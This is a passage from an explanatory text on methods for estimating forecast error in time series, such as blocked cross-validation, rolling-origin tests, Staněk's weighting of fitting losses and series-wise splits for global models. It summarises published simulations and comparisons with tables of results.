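| Last six years | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 3.32 |
| Actual error, next year | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 3.44 |

In the stationary series, the estimates from blocked folds and rolling-origin are both within 4 per cent of the actual error. Blocked folds are more precise because they test the model on all 30 years. With independent observations, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.28 for blocked folds, 0.38 for rolling-origin and 0.60 for testing on only the last six years.

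In the correlated series, gaps make the estimate of next year's error too high, because next year's forecast benefits from the years just before it. Gaps work better for forecasts further ahead. When the correlation is 0.8, for example, the actual error for a distant year is 1.26, and the estimate is 1.15 with gaps and 0.98 without them.

In the rising series, every method underestimates the error, but testing on the last six years comes closest. The rolling-origin estimate is 30 per cent too low because its early forecasts come from shorter records, whose means lag less behind the trend. A forecaster would normally include the trend in the model, but the same problem arises with any change the model does not capture.

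### Comparisons on stationary and changing series

The case for blocked folds began with experiments by Bergmeir and Benítez (2012) on artificial and real stationary series. They compared several kinds of cross-validation with a test on the last part of the series. According to Schnaubelt, they found that using cross-validation on time series did no practical harm and gave more robust error estimates than testing on the last part. They recommended blocked cross-validation.

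Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez (2014) studied forecasts of whether a series would go up or down. In their experiments on stationary series, blocked cross-validation with gaps gave more accurate error estimates than the usual test on the end of the series. They found blocked folds preferable especially for small samples.

Cerqueira and colleagues also tested changing series. They later expanded their comparison from 62 real series to 174. For each series, they estimated a model's error from the first 70 per cent of the data and measured its actual error on the rest.

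Blocked cross-validation had the best average rank on the 97 stationary series. Ordinary k-fold and modified cross-validation did worst, although ordinary k-fold had ranked first on the 31 stationary series in the smaller study. The larger sample is better evidence, so the earlier result is not a good reason to use random folds. On the 77 non-stationary series, repeated holdout did best, followed by blocked cross-validation with and without gaps. Ordinary k-fold again did worst. Random folds tended to underestimate the error, while most of the other methods tended to overestimate it.

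To test the effect of length, the team also took 90 of the series and estimated the error from the first 100 observations, then the first 200, and so on up to 900. The methods' relative positions stayed much the same. This suggests that stationarity matters more than length in that range, but a short annual record may behave differently, since the series were mostly hourly or daily and the shortest samples had 100 observations.

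### Slowly changing series

Real series differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one method does better. Schnaubelt therefore simulated autoregressions and changed one feature at a time, such as the mean or the coefficients that link each value to earlier ones. In each simulation of 10,000 observations, he estimated the error from the first 80 per cent and measured it on the last 20 per cent. He repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of change.

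The table shows the typical (root mean squared) gap between the estimated and actual error for a linear regression. The error is the share of the outcome's variance that the model failed to explain, so the gaps are in percentage points. The table includes two versions of rolling-origin, one tested on the next block of data and the other on all later data.

| Change in the series | Random folds | Blocked folds | Rolling-origin, next block | Rolling-origin, all later data | Last 10 per cent |
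|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean jumps at random | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Coefficients shrink by a tenth | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients jump at random | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Cross-validation was slightly better than forward testing when nothing changed or when the coefficients moved in cycles, since the past then contains conditions similar to future ones. Forward testing was clearly better when the coefficients shrank or jumped. Random folds were never much better than blocked folds, and they were far worse when the mean jumped. The differences were smaller when the model predicted only the direction of the next change.

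Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for an autoregression with one coefficient. Let φ₁ be the coefficient in the training period and φ₂ the coefficient in the test period. If the coefficient changes smoothly enough, the share of variance that the model explains is roughly

explained share = φ₂² - (φ₂ - φ₁)² - (1 - φ₁²)/m

The second term is the error added by fitting the model to data from a period when the relation was different, and the third is the error added by estimating the coefficient from only m observations. Forward testing tends to reduce the second term, and cross-validation reduces the third.

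Losing training data matters more when the series is short. If the coefficient is 0.5, reducing the training set from 32 observations to 20 raises the forecast error as much as a change of 0.12 in the coefficient between the training and test periods. With 100 times as much data, going from 3,200 observations to 2,000 has the same effect as a change of only 0.012. A small drift can therefore determine which method is best for a long series, but for a short series the drift must be much larger to justify giving up training data.

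Schnaubelt's simulations support this. He kept the total decline in the coefficients at a tenth and varied the series length from 250 to 50,000 observations. Below about 2,000 observations, cross-validation gave the most accurate error estimates, especially with blocked folds. Forward testing was better for longer series, and for the longest ones, testing on the last 10 per cent of the data was best.

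The best method also depended on how much the coefficients changed. With 10,000 observations, all the methods except the last-block test did about equally well for declines of up to about 6 per cent. Rolling-origin was best for declines from there up to 18 per cent. The last-block test was best for larger declines, because the relation had changed so much that only the most recent data were a good guide to the future.

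Schnaubelt checked the results on real data, using daily returns of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015. He drew 1,000 samples, each of 250 shares over about five years, and fitted models to predict which shares would do better than the median share that day. For random forests, the estimated error rate was too low by 0.89 percentage points with random folds, 0.41 with blocked folds and 0.17 with rolling-origin tests on all later data. These biases are large because models for this task are typically right only about 54 per cent of the time. However, each sample had 250,000 cases, so this is evidence about large data sets that change over time, not about short series.

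### Choosing between models

In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) tested ten methods of choosing a forecasting model on 3,111 time series, most of them daily series from M4, a large forecasting competition. For each series, they used each method to choose among 50 models, then compared the chosen model's error on later data with the best model's.

No method found the best model more than 10 per cent of the time, but a random choice would have found it only 2 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage by which the chosen model's error typically exceeded the best model's.

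| Method | Under 1,000 observations (371 series) | Over 1,000 observations (2,740 series) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked folds with gaps | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| Random folds | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| Blocked folds | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| Rolling-origin in blocks | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| Rolling-origin in blocks, early tests dropped | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Repeated holdout | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Sliding window in blocks | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Last 30 per cent | 2.25 | 0.51 |

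The single test on the last 30 per cent did worst in both groups. Differences between most of the other methods were tiny compared with the variation between series. Random folds did nearly as well as any other method on the shorter series, probably because their bias was similar for many of the models.

The sliding window did relatively badly on the shorter series because each model was fitted to only a tenth of the data. Rolling-origin evaluation in ten blocks also fits its first model to a tenth of the data, which would be four observations in a series of 40. Dropping the first few tests saved computing and did not change the average result on the shorter series. With 40 observations, it therefore makes sense to start testing at about observation 20.

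Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for economic forecasts. They forecast five monthly US series, including unemployment and inflation, and compared several ways of choosing the models' settings, among them k-fold cross-validation and a test that kept the data in time order. They recommended k-fold as best practice, even though economies change. Their finding is about which settings led to good forecasts, however, not whether the cross-validated error was accurate.

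### Using the fitting errors to reduce noise

Forward tests are imprecise partly because they score only the most recent observations. Staněk (2021), in *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity*, reduces this imprecision by also using the losses on the fitting data. Fitting losses are too low on average, but their bias cancels if the forecaster adds some of them and subtracts others in the right proportions.

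Suppose there are 20 observations and the forecaster wants the error of a model fitted to 16:

1. Fit the model to observations 1 to 16. Record its losses on these observations and on the held-out observations, 17 to 20.
2. Fit it again to observations 5 to 20 and record its losses on those.
3. Add the losses from the first fit and subtract those from the second, using the weights below.

| Observations | Weight of each loss, first fit | Weight of each loss, second fit | Net weight |
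|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.048 | | 0.048 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.096 | -0.048 | 0.048 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.146 | -0.096 | 0.050 |
| 13 to 16 | 0.197 | -0.146 | 0.051 |
| 17 to 20 | 0.250 | -0.197 | 0.053 |

The ordinary estimate uses only the four held-out losses, with a weight of 0.25 each. If observation 18 were extreme, its held-out loss would be large, but so would its fitting loss in the second fit. Subtracting most of that fitting loss removes much of the error caused by the extreme value. The net weights are all close to 1/20, so chance variation in the outcomes is spread over all 20 observations instead of four.

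The subtraction does not bias the estimate if the series is stationary. The first four observations then have the same expected loss in both fitting samples, and their weights are 0.048 in the first fit and -0.048 in the second, so their losses cancel on average. The losses at every other position in the sample cancel in the same way, leaving only the expected held-out loss.

The weights depend on how strongly the losses from the two fits are correlated, which the forecaster has to estimate. A poor estimate of this correlation makes the method less precise but does not bias it. The method still estimates the error of a model fitted to 16 observations, which is slightly higher than the error of one fitted to all 20.

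Staněk simulated time series from an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9. In the shortest series, with 50 observations for fitting and 25 for testing, the new method reduced the variance of the error estimate by 45 per cent. In longer series with a tenth of the data for testing, the reduction was about 90 per cent.

The gains were smaller on the 100,000 real series of the M4 competition, about 90 per cent of which had a trend. Staněk tested two standard forecasting methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, with the form of each chosen automatically. The table shows how much the new weights reduced the mean squared difference between the estimated errors and the actual errors on later data.

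| Frequency | Series | Forecasts tested per series | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 3.5% | -1.7% |
| All series | 100,000 | | 13.0% | 10.6% |

These figures probably understate the improvement, because part of the remaining difference is noise in the actual errors, which are averages over a few forecasts. The new weights hardly helped in choosing between the two forecasting methods. They led to the better one for 56.1 per cent of the series, compared with 55.8 per cent for ordinary rolling-window tests and 51.2 per cent for AIC. The method is therefore worth considering for estimating the size of future errors, but less so for choosing a model.

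### Many short series that share one model

A forecaster may have 40 observations from each of several hundred shops or hospitals, and fit one model to all of them. This makes it possible to divide the data by series as well as by time. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, tested several ways of doing so. With five folds, the procedure is as follows:

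1. Divide the series at random into five groups and set one group aside.
2. Fit the model to the other four groups, leaving out the last few observations of each series.
3. Forecast the last few observations of each series in the group set aside, giving the model that series' earlier values as inputs.
4. Repeat this for the other groups and average the losses.

The model therefore has to forecast the future of series it was not fitted to. The usual alternative is to fit the model to the earlier part of every series and test it on the later part.

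They compared the two approaches on 11 collections containing 5,776 series, using ten kinds of neural network. Some of the series were short, such as the 756 quarterly series from the M3 competition, which had about 49 observations each. In the main experiment, 30 per cent of the series were left out of fitting and cross-validation and appeared only in the final test, as would happen with sales from shops that open after the model is built. A second experiment had no new series.

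The table gives the average gap between estimated and actual error, and the actual forecast error of the chosen model. Both are relative to the average error of a forecast that repeats the value from the last comparable season.

| Method | Gap, with new series | Forecast error, with new series | Gap, no new series | Forecast error, no new series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by time only | 0.109 | 0.883 | 0.092 | 0.849 |
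| Five folds of whole series | 0.124 | 0.877 | 0.108 | 0.861 |
| One random split of series | 0.141 | 0.858 | 0.109 | 0.864 |
| Five random draws of series | 0.140 | 0.857 | 0.127 | 0.859 |

Splitting only by time gave the most accurate error estimates in both experiments. Splitting by series led to better forecasts when new series appeared, presumably because it favoured models that work on unfamiliar series, but this advantage disappeared when there were no new series. Splitting by time also underestimated the error more often than five folds of whole series did. When there were new series, the rates were 32 per cent and 26 per cent respectively.

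The evidence that splitting by series improves forecasts is not very strong. Much of the average difference comes from one collection of 21 weather series. Without that collection, the forecast error with new series is 0.859 for splitting by time and 0.850 for the best method that splits by series. Five folds of whole series give a higher error than either, at 0.870.

Having many series also does not fully make up for having few years. If every test covers the same last four quarters, a recession in that year affects most of the series at once. The forecaster may then learn little from hundreds of forecasts about how the model would do in an ordinary year. Repeating the test from several earlier dates can reduce this problem, but the earlier the date, the fewer observations are left for fitting.
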